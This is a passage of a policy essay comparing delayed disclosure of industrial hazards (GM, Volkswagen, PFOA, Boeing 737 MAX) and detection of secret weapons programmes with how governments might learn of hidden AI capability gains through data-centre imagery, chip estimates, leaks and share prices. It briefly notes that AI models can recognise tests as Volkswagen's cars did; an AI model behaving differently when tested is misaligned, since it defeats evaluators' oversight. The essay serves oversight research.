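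Even officials who suspected Volkswagen could be misled. In January 2015 California refused to approve Audi's larger diesel engine until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that it did not have the same problem. Audi gave a false presentation on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day.

### PFOA at DuPont and 3M

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon. According to the EPA's memorandum on its case against the company (EPA 2013), DuPont first had evidence that PFOA passes from a pregnant woman to her fetus on 15 June 1981, from the blood of its own workers. A 1976 law required companies to tell the EPA "immediately" of information that reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk, which EWG, an environmental campaign group, describes as a 15-day deadline. The EPA learned of the blood results 7,204 days after DuPont did, on 6 March 2001, from Robert Bilott,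 a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company over polluted drinking water.

DuPont argued that the 1981 blood results merely confirmed animal data it had already submitted. The EPA had no human data of this kind and considered the results highly significant. In May 1997 it had requested all "known toxicological information" about PFOA, which in effect included the blood results, but DuPont left them out of its answer a month later. The EPA did not confirm the omission until it went through its files in early 2004.

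The EPA filed its first complaint against DuPont that July. DuPont settled in 2005 for a $10.25 million penalty and about $6 million of environmental projects. The maximum possible penalty for withholding the 1981 results alone was $183.8 million, but the EPA feared that a judge might apply a five-year time limit or treat the omission as less serious. A DuPont spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently and admitted no liability, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

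The record of 3M, which made PFOA and related chemicals, is more mixed. An exhibit list from EPA (2016) includes a substantial-risk letter that 3M sent on 20 March 1981, so the agency had some information before DuPont's blood results existed. According to EPA's *Consent Agreement and Final Order*, 3M also reported finding such chemicals in its workers' blood. But it began reporting them in wildlife and in the general population's blood only in May 1998, although 3M's researchers had found them in fish in the 1970s, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*.

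In spring 2000 the EPA asked 3M for everything it had not yet submitted, and by the end of the year the company had handed over about 1,300 studies. 3M later asked the agency to move 34 of these to its substantial-risk file. EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006) lists a penalty of about $1.5 million for 244 alleged violations, most of them unrelated to these chemicals' toxicity. 3M had disclosed all 244 under an audit agreement and neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

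In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) report a longer delay. They read 39 internal industry documents and found that companies knew by 1970 that PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA, were highly toxic when inhaled, 40 years before public health researchers did. Those 40 years seem to end in about 2011, when a scientific panel linked PFOA to human disease, but published animal studies had warned by the late 1980s that PFOA might be a severe health risk. The documents also came from lawsuits in which Bilott was seeking evidence against the companies. The 20-year delay between DuPont's blood results and the EPA's discovery of them is much better established.

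### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing originally meant it to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but extended it to low speeds. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had discovered this change in November 2016 and had hidden it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides what training pilots need. The group then dropped MCAS from its report on the aircraft, and US airlines' manuals did not describe it.

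That group learned of the change only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling crews how to respond if the nose pitched down. In December its analysts estimated that the fault, if not repaired, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the model three days later.

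Some people at Boeing had seen signs of danger earlier. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. According to the 2021 agreement, other Boeing employees had told FAA engineers about the extension to low speeds. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud. The two-year interval therefore applies to only one office of the FAA and rests on Boeing's admission.

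An FAA rule gives manufacturers 24 hours to report a defect after they determine that it has caused, or could cause, certain dangerous events. But extending MCAS was a deliberate design change, so Boeing could easily decide it wasn't a defect. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems while the FAA is certifying an aircraft, whether or not anything has failed.

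### The intervals

| Case | People in the firm knew | Regulator learned | Interval | Regulator acted | Duty to report | What broke the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM: switch turns too easily | Before production in 2002 | Complaints from 2003; GM's notice on 7 February 2014 | About 12 years to the notice | 26 February 2014, investigation | Five working days after the firm decides a defect affects safety | A lawsuit |
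| GM: switch disables airbags | Spring 2012 | 7 February 2014 | About 20 months | 26 February 2014, investigation | The same | A lawsuit |
| Volkswagen | May 2006 | 19 August 2015 | 9 years 3 months | 18 September 2015, notice of violation | Before sale, for every relevant device | An outside road test, then an employee |
| DuPont: PFOA reaches the fetus | 15 June 1981 | 6 March 2001 | 19 years 9 months | July 2004, complaint | Immediately | A lawsuit |
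| 3M: chemicals in wildlife | 1970s | May 1998 | At least 18 years | Spring 2000, request for studies | Immediately | The company |
| Boeing: MCAS at low speeds | November 2016 | After 29 October 2018 | About 2 years | 7 November 2018, directive; 13 March 2019, grounding | 24 hours after the firm determines there is a dangerous defect | An accident |

The length of the legal deadline had almost no effect on these intervals. DuPont had to report immediately but took almost 20 years, and GM took 20 months when it had five working days. California's regulators began to suspect Volkswagen because outsiders had tested its cars. None of the other regulators found the hazard through a routine inspection or a scheduled report.

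Lawsuits exposed two of the hazards because the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine the companies' parts and documents. People have no reason to sue over a capability gain that has not hurt anyone.

### How the knowledge failed to travel

At GM, the people who knew about the switch and the people who knew about the airbags went years without combining what they knew. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that the problem passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without any identifiable person making a decision. OpenAI's teams had a similar problem before the Hugging Face break-in. A law concerned with what "the company" knew cannot make departments share information with each other, but it can require a senior person to ask every department what it knows.

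Volkswagen and DuPont could not claim ignorance, because the right people at both companies understood the facts. Volkswagen lied about them, and DuPont relied on a narrow reading of what it had to report. AI companies have similar room for interpretation, since California lets a developer decide whether an episode shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. A company can also put off the decision that starts the reporting deadline, as GM's case shows. In its settlement with GM, NHTSA tried to prevent this by barring the company from delaying recall meetings on the grounds that it had not yet found a defect's exact cause. For a year, GM also had to send a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering.

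Regulators also let companies do much of the testing. The EPA accepted test results from manufacturers and published its driving test in advance, so Volkswagen knew what its software had to recognise. The FAA deputised some of Boeing's own employees to check the company's work. According to the House committee, some of them knew about the 2012 simulator result and did not pass it on. California's emergency office is in a weaker position than either agency because it receives only summaries of tests that AI developers have designed and run themselves. AI models can also recognise tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody has programmed them to.

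NHTSA had the information about GM's cars but missed the pattern. It received about 330 complaints a day in 2014. One employee, who spent half the day on other work, sorted each complaint in seconds and set about 90% aside. The three screeners who handled airbag complaints had no training in airbags. Manufacturers sorted their own reports into 24 broad categories, and the Center for Auto Safety quotes Valukas's finding that the switch defect could appear in at least five of them. From 2012 GM sent many of its reports in a newer word-processing format that NHTSA's software could not read, and nobody noticed until after the recall. NHTSA's director of defect investigations told the Office of Inspector General that the agency relied on the "honor system", and it had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records.

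NHTSA later admitted that its staff had not understood airbag technology and had failed to challenge what GM told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. auto safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015). Of the four cases, this is the closest to what could happen under the state AI laws. NHTSA's early-warning reports also came quarterly, in the companies' own words, to a small office that seldom checked them. Half of its senior screeners used them less because they arrived too late. Even if a state office received an AI developer's summary on time, it could miss a capability gain in the same way.

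### Regulators that learn within hours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. These resident inspectors work on site every day, read the operators' logs and attend their meetings. The plant must give them the same immediate access that its regular employees have. They can notice a problem before anyone has decided whether to report it, so the NRC avoids much of the delay of waiting for the plant to file a report.

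Plant operators must also telephone the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed around the clock, about a long list of events. They must call within an hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and within eight hours of some less urgent problems. They must report the shutdown even if every safety system worked perfectly and nobody was in danger. A full written report usually follows within 60 days.

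American banks have had a similar rule since 2022. A bank must tell its federal regulator about a serious computer incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. An incident counts as serious if it has materially disrupted the bank's important services or is reasonably likely to. The bank can give notice by email or telephone and does not have to explain the cause. Regulators also keep examiners at the largest banks, so some examiners may know about an incident before the bank reports it.

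The EPA's law also required companies to report "immediately", so short deadlines alone do not explain why these regimes are fast. The most useful difference is what triggers a report. It is clear whether a reactor has shut down, and nobody has to prove that the shutdown shows a substantial risk to the public. The first notice is also easy to send, because the regulator doesn't expect a finished investigation. Companies know that an inspector may hear about the event anyway, so they gain little by keeping quiet. Nuclear plants and banks also need the regulator's permission to operate, so they risk far more than a fine if they lie.

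The banking rule is weaker on one of these points. Its 36 hours start when the bank "determines" that an incident has occurred, so a bank could delay that decision, as GM did. However, a failed payment system would be harder to hide than a faulty switch, because customers would start to complain within minutes.

Neither regime always works. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years even though the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms on record, and the Federal Reserve concluded that they had not pressed the bank hard enough. As with the 737 MAX after its first crash, regulators knew a good deal about the danger but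 acted too late.

AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor shutdown. A developer could report when a model's score on an agreed test passes a fixed level, but a test can become too easy, or can understate the model's ability if the model has the wrong tools. A resident inspector could avoid some of these problems by watching staff use the model, but would need to know enough about AI research to tell an important result from ordinary progress, which even Anthropic's staff at first found difficult with Mythos.

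### How far the comparison holds

These four cases are famous because they went badly. Official inquiries seldom examine a defect that a company reported within days and then repaired. NHTSA reported in 2015 that since 2000 it had influenced the recall of an average of nearly 9 million vehicles a year, and most of those recalls never made headlines.

Suppose that companies discover 1,000 hazards at a steady rate over many years. They report 950 of them within a week and hide the other 50 for five years. The average delay is

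$$\frac{950 \times 7 + 50 \times 1{,}825}{1{,}000} \approx 98 \text{ days}$$

But if only hidden hazards lead to inquiries, anyone who reads the inquiries will think that the average hazard stays hidden for five years. The four cases are therefore very weak evidence of how long a typical company keeps a typical hazard to itself.

They are more informative about what is hidden now. In the same example, the 50 slow cases account for 93% of the total time that hazards spend hidden, so about 93% of the hazards unknown to the regulator at any given moment will be slow ones. A government worried about a secret capability gain wants to know what is hidden now, so it has reason to study the worst cases even if they are rare. The inquiries also leave out any hazards that regulators never discovered, some of which may have stayed hidden even longer.

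The known cases in AI may be biased in the other direction, because they exclude any gains that companies never disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed Mythos and Astra far sooner than any company in the table disclosed its hazard.

Another difference is that an AI capability can grow while the company stays silent. A capable model can help to build a better one, so the last months of a delay may hide more progress than the first. Even if AI sped up progress by a steady factor of 2, a delay as long as GM's would hide more than three years of ordinary progress. GM's switch did not get worse during the delay, so twenty months of silence did roughly twice the harm of ten. PFOA builds up in people's blood and in the environment, but it did not become a more dangerous chemical.

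Evidence of a static hazard also accumulates over time. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the affected GM cars over 11 years, though most did not concern the ignition switch. Anyone with the right equipment could drive a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust. Outsiders have nothing comparable to examine when only the developer's staff can use an AI model.

The difference most favourable to AI companies is that disclosing a capability gain is often good for business. DuPont could not have sold more Teflon by publishing its blood results, but an AI developer can attract customers, investors and staff by announcing a better model. This should make most capability gains much easier to discover than industrial hazards.

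Volkswagen advertised its cars as "clean diesel" while its engineers hid how the cars passed emissions tests. An AI developer could likewise publicize a model's mathematical ability without mentioning its hacking ability. A developer that earns more by keeping a model for its own research would have as little to gain from telling the government as DuPont had in 1981.

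## How outsiders detected secret breakthroughs in the past

A trooper or a lawyer can examine a car with a faulty switch once it is on the road, but governments have also had to find out about work that nobody outside could see, usually in a rival state. Outsiders who learned of secret advances relied on five kinds of evidence: an unexplained silence, unusual supplies, by-products such as fallout, price movements, and people who talked.

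### Papers that stopped appearing

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Two years later Flyorov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, looked through foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared. He concluded that Western physicists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

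Flyorov was right about the Americans. According to Physics Today, the physicist Leo Szilard had been pressing colleagues since 1939 to keep fission research secret. This precaution against Germany alerted the Soviet Union. The silence had lasted two years when Flyorov noticed it, according to the Linda Hall Library. The library names *Physical Review Letters* among the journals he searched, but that journal began only in 1958. The American papers had appeared in its parent, the *Physical Review*.

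Flyorov's letter may have helped start the Soviet bomb project, but Stalin's government also had evidence from spies. The army recalled him from the front only in 1943, as intelligence confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Silence is weak evidence when something else could explain it. No American had responded to the 1940 discovery either, and Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that the Soviet Union then had a pact with Hitler, which was reason enough not to reply. Suppose Flyorov had put the chance of a Western bomb project at 20% before opening the journals. If such a project would empty them of fission papers 90% of the time, and the war alone would do so 10% of the time, the chance rises to

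$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 69\%$$

If the war alone would have emptied the journals half the time, the chance rises only to 31%.

### Fogged film

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. On 6 August a mill in Vincennes, Indiana, made a batch of strawboard that Kodak used to pack X-ray film, and after about two weeks the film showed fogged spots. The Kodak physicist Julian Webb found that the board gave off beta radiation but no alpha radiation, which ruled out natural sources such as radium. The radiation halved about every 30 days, which matched cerium-141, a product of nuclear fission. Webb concluded that wind had probably carried the cerium from New Mexico and that river water had brought it into the mill.

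Fstoppers' *How Kodak Discovered the Atomic Bomb* tells a popular version of the story, which attributes the fogging to corn husks and iodine-131. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, which does not fit Webb's measurements. Kodak also did not discover the bomb, because the film fogged after the weapon was public knowledge. The mill made the board on the day the United States bombed Hiroshima and President Truman announced what the weapon was.

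The episode does show that a company with a sensitive enough product can detect a distant nuclear test by accident. Officials took this seriously. ORAU's *Kodak Film Fogged by the Trinity Test (1945)* says that a consultant at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wrote to Webb for details in 1947, and that Webb, aware the matter was sensitive, did not publish until 1949. *U.S. Warned Film Plants, Not Public, About Nuclear Fallout* (Wald, 1997) reports that in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission regularly warned film manufacturers about fallout while assuring the public that it was harmless.

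### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on a paper filter. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, 25 days after it happened.

Most of that time went into confirming the detection. Northrup and Rock, in an insiders' account for the CIA's journal, write that the first filter gave 85 counts a minute, when any reading above 50 set off an alert. Under the threshold of 100 used until 1 August, that filter would not have set off an alert, though a second one from the same plane, which gave 153, would have. It was the system's 112th alert, and according to Burr (2009) all the others had natural causes, such as earthquakes. Planes collected more than 500 further radioactive samples, the British flew their own missions, and the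 US Navy found fission products in rainwater. An outside panel then reviewed the evidence and wanted a few more days for analysis, but the White House heard that a rumour was about to break and released the news at once.

The first Soviet nuclear test took place above ground, and Northrup and Rock report that the seismic network recorded nothing. Analysts found faint sound waves only when they went back through the records later. One popular account, RallyPoint's *Truman reveals Soviet Union is now a nuclear power, Sept. 23, 1949*, mistakenly credits the detection to monitoring stations that recorded the tremors of an underground test.

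The monitoring system existed because a few officials had insisted on it before most experts thought it necessary. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 General Leslie Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American bomb project, believed the Soviets were still ten years away from a bomb. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pressed for monitoring anyway. The Air Force asked for $30 million, which reviewers cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. In September 1949, while laboratories were analysing the Soviet dust, a defence research board ordered a further cut and then had to reverse it.

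The intelligence estimates did much worse than the filters. In 1946 US intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, with mid-1950 the earliest possible. It repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion and three days before Truman's announcement. The analysts evidently did not know about the filter results.

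### Thirty tons of calcium

The analysts had already received a sign that the Soviet project was large. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. Starting in December 1946, the engineer reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States made three to five tons a year, so the plant was producing at least 72 times as much. Nobody knew of any non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity. In July a source supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for a Soviet uranium plant.

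The CIA calculated from the calcium that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviets lacked the ore for this. In fact, the Soviets were already mining usable uranium in the Urals.

The first report from Bitterfeld came 32 months before the explosion, the earliest warning in any of these cases, but the analysts responsible for acting on it explained it away. Steury suggests that these analysts, mostly scientists, may have been unused to "softer" evidence from secret sources. A colleague of theirs blamed hubris. In June 1947, their worst-case estimate was that the Soviets could have a bomb by January 1950 if they moved as fast as the Americans had. That estimate was only four months late, but the analysts went on to call a different date most probable.

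### What the stock market knew

Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military. In the early 1950s his colleagues would not tell him which metal was the essential ingredient of the new hydrogen bomb. He looked up which companies produced the candidates, including lithium, beryllium and thorium, and followed their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's rose sharply. By his own account, he circulated a memo in January 1954 and was told two days later to withdraw it. On 1 March the United States tested its first bomb fuelled with a lithium compound.

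Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) uses *Wall Street Journal* prices, which show a low of $3.50 in September 1953 and $5.125 at the end of the year. The shares did not pass $13 until 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test, so Alchian may have merged two memories. Newhard also writes that Alchian's paper was confiscated and destroyed, but the recollections he quotes are milder. In one, Alchian agreed to suppress the paper and "put it away".

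Newhard finds that the shares rose 461% over 1954, but nearly all of that rise came after Alchian wrote his memo in January. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tests the months that Alchian could have seen. Between August and December 1953 the shares rose by more than 20%, and for several weeks from mid-November the rise was larger than their usual fluctuations could explain. The result is fragile, because the rise is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the period used to measure those fluctuations ends in June instead of July.

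Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy. On 30 November the company reported nine-month profits almost seven times those of the year before, and demand for lithium in grease and ceramics was growing. The secret was also imperfectly kept. *Popular Science* had guessed in 1952 that lithium might go into the bomb, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret model of the bomb. A random guess among four metals would also have had a one-in-four chance of being right.

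Alchian identified the right ingredient, and RAND's management took his answer seriously enough to suppress it. But he already knew that a bomb was coming and had a short list of possible ingredients. Someone without that knowledge would have seen only a small company's shares rise.

### A discovery that left no trace

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need, and much of the internet's security now depends on it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a practical method, RSA, the following year.

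Three employees of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, had discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis argued in 1970 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found something very close to Diffie and Hellman's method in 1974. GCHQ revealed their work in December 1997, 27 years after Ellis's first papers. Its spokesman described the release as part of the new Labour government's drive for openness, according to a press report copied to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1997).

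Nobody outside GCHQ seems to have worked out that it had discovered public-key cryptography. The discovery took a few people and some paper, so outsiders had no purchases or waste to detect. GCHQ was not using the method much either. In a December 1977 paper quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis wrote that it had only now reached the stage of "being considered for possible applications". In *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), the cryptographer Matt Blaze recalled one faint clue: he had heard "spook-types" use GCHQ's name for the idea, "non-secret encryption", though the phrase would have meant little to anyone who did not already know the secret.

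Outsiders independently discovered public-key cryptography six years after GCHQ did, but GCHQ's earlier discovery stayed secret for 27 years. If Diffie and Hellman had worked on something else, the British lead might have lasted much longer, and outsiders would not have known it existed.

### Two programmes that people gave away

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then built a huge research organisation, Biopreparat, to develop them under civilian cover. In late October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme.

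Outsiders suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme before Pasechnik. When anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the CIA blamed biological weapons research, but the Kremlin denied it and outsiders could not establish who was right. The outbreak was a by-product, like the dust of 1949, but it was evidence of a single accident and did not reveal the size of the programme. A laboratory that grows dangerous germs for weapons can also look much like one that studies them to make vaccines.

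British officials believed Pasechnik and quietly told the Americans, but President George H. W. Bush did not raise the subject when he met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December, according to the National Security Archive. The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik in January 1993, though some later accounts date the first press reports naming him to 1994. Pasechnik himself had only partial knowledge, since Biopreparat's staff lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

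Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was also very large. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, valued it at $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and put its workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. International inspectors visited Iraq throughout, but they checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, as late as November 1990. Iraq later admitted that it had planned to divert this material to a bomb after the inspectors left, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

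An Iraqi engineer who defected after the Gulf War of 1991 revealed the most important part of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which was enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the 1940s. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts had discounted the possibility because they considered calutrons slow and inefficient. The Iraq Inquiry found that the British learned of Iraq's main enrichment route only from post-war intelligence. Iraq gave an account of its "peaceful" programme on 7 July, after inspections in May and June. A physicist has since claimed to have noticed signs of Iraq's interest at the CERN laboratory in Geneva in 1979, but the claim appeared after the programme was public and is hard to check.

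### Which secrets leak

| Case | Kind of sign | Delay | Did anyone in authority believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western fission research | Silence | About 2 years, from the last papers to Flyorov's letter | Unclear; spies confirmed it |
| Trinity test | By-products | At least 5 weeks, but the bomb was public after 3 | Yes |
| Soviet bomb: calcium | Supplies | None; the sign came 32 months before the test | No |
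| Soviet bomb: fallout | By-products | 25 days | Yes, after checks |
| Lithium in the hydrogen bomb | Prices | About 2 years 7 months, from the decision to produce it to Alchian's memo | Apparently; RAND suppressed the memo |
| Public-key cryptography | None that outsiders understood | 27 years; 6 until others found the idea | Nobody had anything to believe |
| Soviet biological weapons | People; by-products in 1979 | More than 14 years | Yes, but Bush did not raise it at Malta |
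| Iraq's calutrons | People | About 10 years | Not until after the war |

All the physical programmes in the table left traces, but two of them stayed largely hidden for ten years or more. The common view that supplies and waste give physical programmes away, while mathematics and software can stay secret for decades, is therefore only partly right about physical programmes. Outsiders did best at detecting the Soviet bomb, because its explosion released material with no innocent source and planes were already flying with filters to catch it. But the 25 days count only from the explosion. Stalin had decided to push for a bomb in 1945, and for four years the Americans badly misjudged his progress.

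Disbelief misled analysts as much as secrecy did. They dismissed the evidence about calcium because they thought the Soviets had too little uranium, and the evidence about calutrons because they thought no sensible country would use them. Both times they reasoned from what the United States already knew or would have done. More data of the same kind might not have changed their minds.

The second half, about mathematics, fits the GCHQ case but has little other evidence behind it. One example cannot show how long such secrets usually last, and outsiders know of this one only because the agency chose to publish it. Any secrets that nobody has disclosed or rediscovered are missing from the table. Still, the reasoning is sound. When an idea needs no special materials, the only clues for outsiders are a halt in publication and the people involved, and a small group that has never published on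 the subject has no publications to halt.

A frontier model falls between the two kinds. It needs data centres full of chips, but a better training method may need nothing the developer does not already have. Even detection as fast as in 1949 would be slow in a takeoff, because at a progress multiplier of 10 the developer would make 250 days' worth of ordinary progress in those 25 days before outsiders noticed.

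## What outsiders can observe of an AI developer

Outsiders can see an AI developer's data centres better than any other part of its work. They can also follow how the company behaves, how markets react to it, how its released models score on tests and what it publishes. Several of these indicators appear only when the company chooses.

### Counting fans from above

An AI data centre gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment stands outdoors, on the roof or around the building. Epoch AI buys satellite images, counts the cooling units and their fans, and estimates from manufacturers' specifications how much heat they can remove. It then calculates

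$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the power, based on which chips the owner was probably installing at the time.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. It expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site estimated at 200 megawatts probably uses between 143 and 280. Errors of a factor of two are possible. When Epoch AI mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much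 for a building of that size. The method is also harder to apply to Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of chips.

Local permits help to check estimates of a data centre's power, because developers usually need permission for backup diesel generators. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Permits and cleared land can also reveal a data centre months or years before it opens. They show where someone could train a large model, but not whether anyone has made a breakthrough there.

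Epoch AI's database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%) and is missing many smaller sites. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so a government would need analysts who can read them.

Electricity use could reveal undeclared sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, but the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After two years at that rate, the same computing power would need only about 51 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small sites. However, a leading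 American developer has little need for an undeclared site, because it can do secret work in a known data centre.

### Chips and the companies that use them

Chip sales give a rough total of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts and press reports to estimate sales in each quarter. Most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the middle estimate. Epoch AI could check one figure against Nvidia's own. It estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Nvidia disclosed. Even an exact count would not show when the chips came into use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that installing them takes between about six weeks and six months.

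Finding out who uses the chips is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. Epoch AI published these estimates on 9 September 2026, more than eight months after the date they describe.

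A company about to automate its research might move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI. If it then moved a fifth of the customers' half, research would gain about 174,000 H100-equivalents, or 20%. The company's total computing power would not change, and its buildings would look the same in satellite images.

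Customers might notice slower answers or tighter limits, but a rush of new customers would have the same effect. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks for public signs that a developer has lost control of an AI system, concludes that open sources cannot currently reveal unusual uses of computing power inside a company. Press reports sometimes help, and Epoch AI used them to estimate that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving customers and $1 billion on research in 2024. But yearly totals would hide a shift that happened in one month.

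Measurements of power draw might distinguish AI development from serving customers, but according to IFP the necessary meters attach to equipment in the data centre, so the operator would have to let someone install them.

### Hiring, silence and leaks

*Signals in the Noise* also recommends watching for hiring, purchases or research that depart from a company's stated plans, and for researchers who leave or voice concern. Each of these can happen without a capability gain. A developer may stop recruiting junior programmers because a model now does their work, or because money is short. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October drew much attention, but the dispute was over how they had handled information and revealed little about the company's next model.

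American physicists had published so much that Flyorov could notice when they went quiet. Hardly anyone would notice if an AI company now stopped publishing its best ideas, because AI developers have disclosed little for years. As IFP recounts, OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on how models improve with scale in 2022, but such disclosures have since become rare.

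Sudden security measures are a better clue. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have become dangerous at hacking. An outsider who saw only the new restrictions could have guessed that the model's abilities had jumped. By October, however, the company had found a hidden recorder in a conference room, which would justify tighter security whatever its models could do.

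The earliest outside sign of Claude Mythos Preview was a draft, left unsecured by mistake, that Fortune (2026) found after the model had been in internal use for 30 days. The draft existed because Anthropic was preparing to tell the public about Mythos, so a company that planned no announcement would not have a similar draft to leak.

### Prices and bets

Investors reacted to the Mythos leak within a day. By the afternoon of 27 March, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Tenable had fallen 5.4% and 8.3%, according to ShareCompare (2026). Those falls followed public news, so they gave officials no extra warning.

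Outsiders have been able to use Anthropic's share price as evidence only since 19 November 2026, when the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, five months after SpaceX, which also develops AI (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed 17% above it, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Half the gain disappeared within hours, though there is no reason to think that Anthropic's models had changed. A secret breakthrough would have to move the price more than such ordinary swings before anyone could detect it this way.

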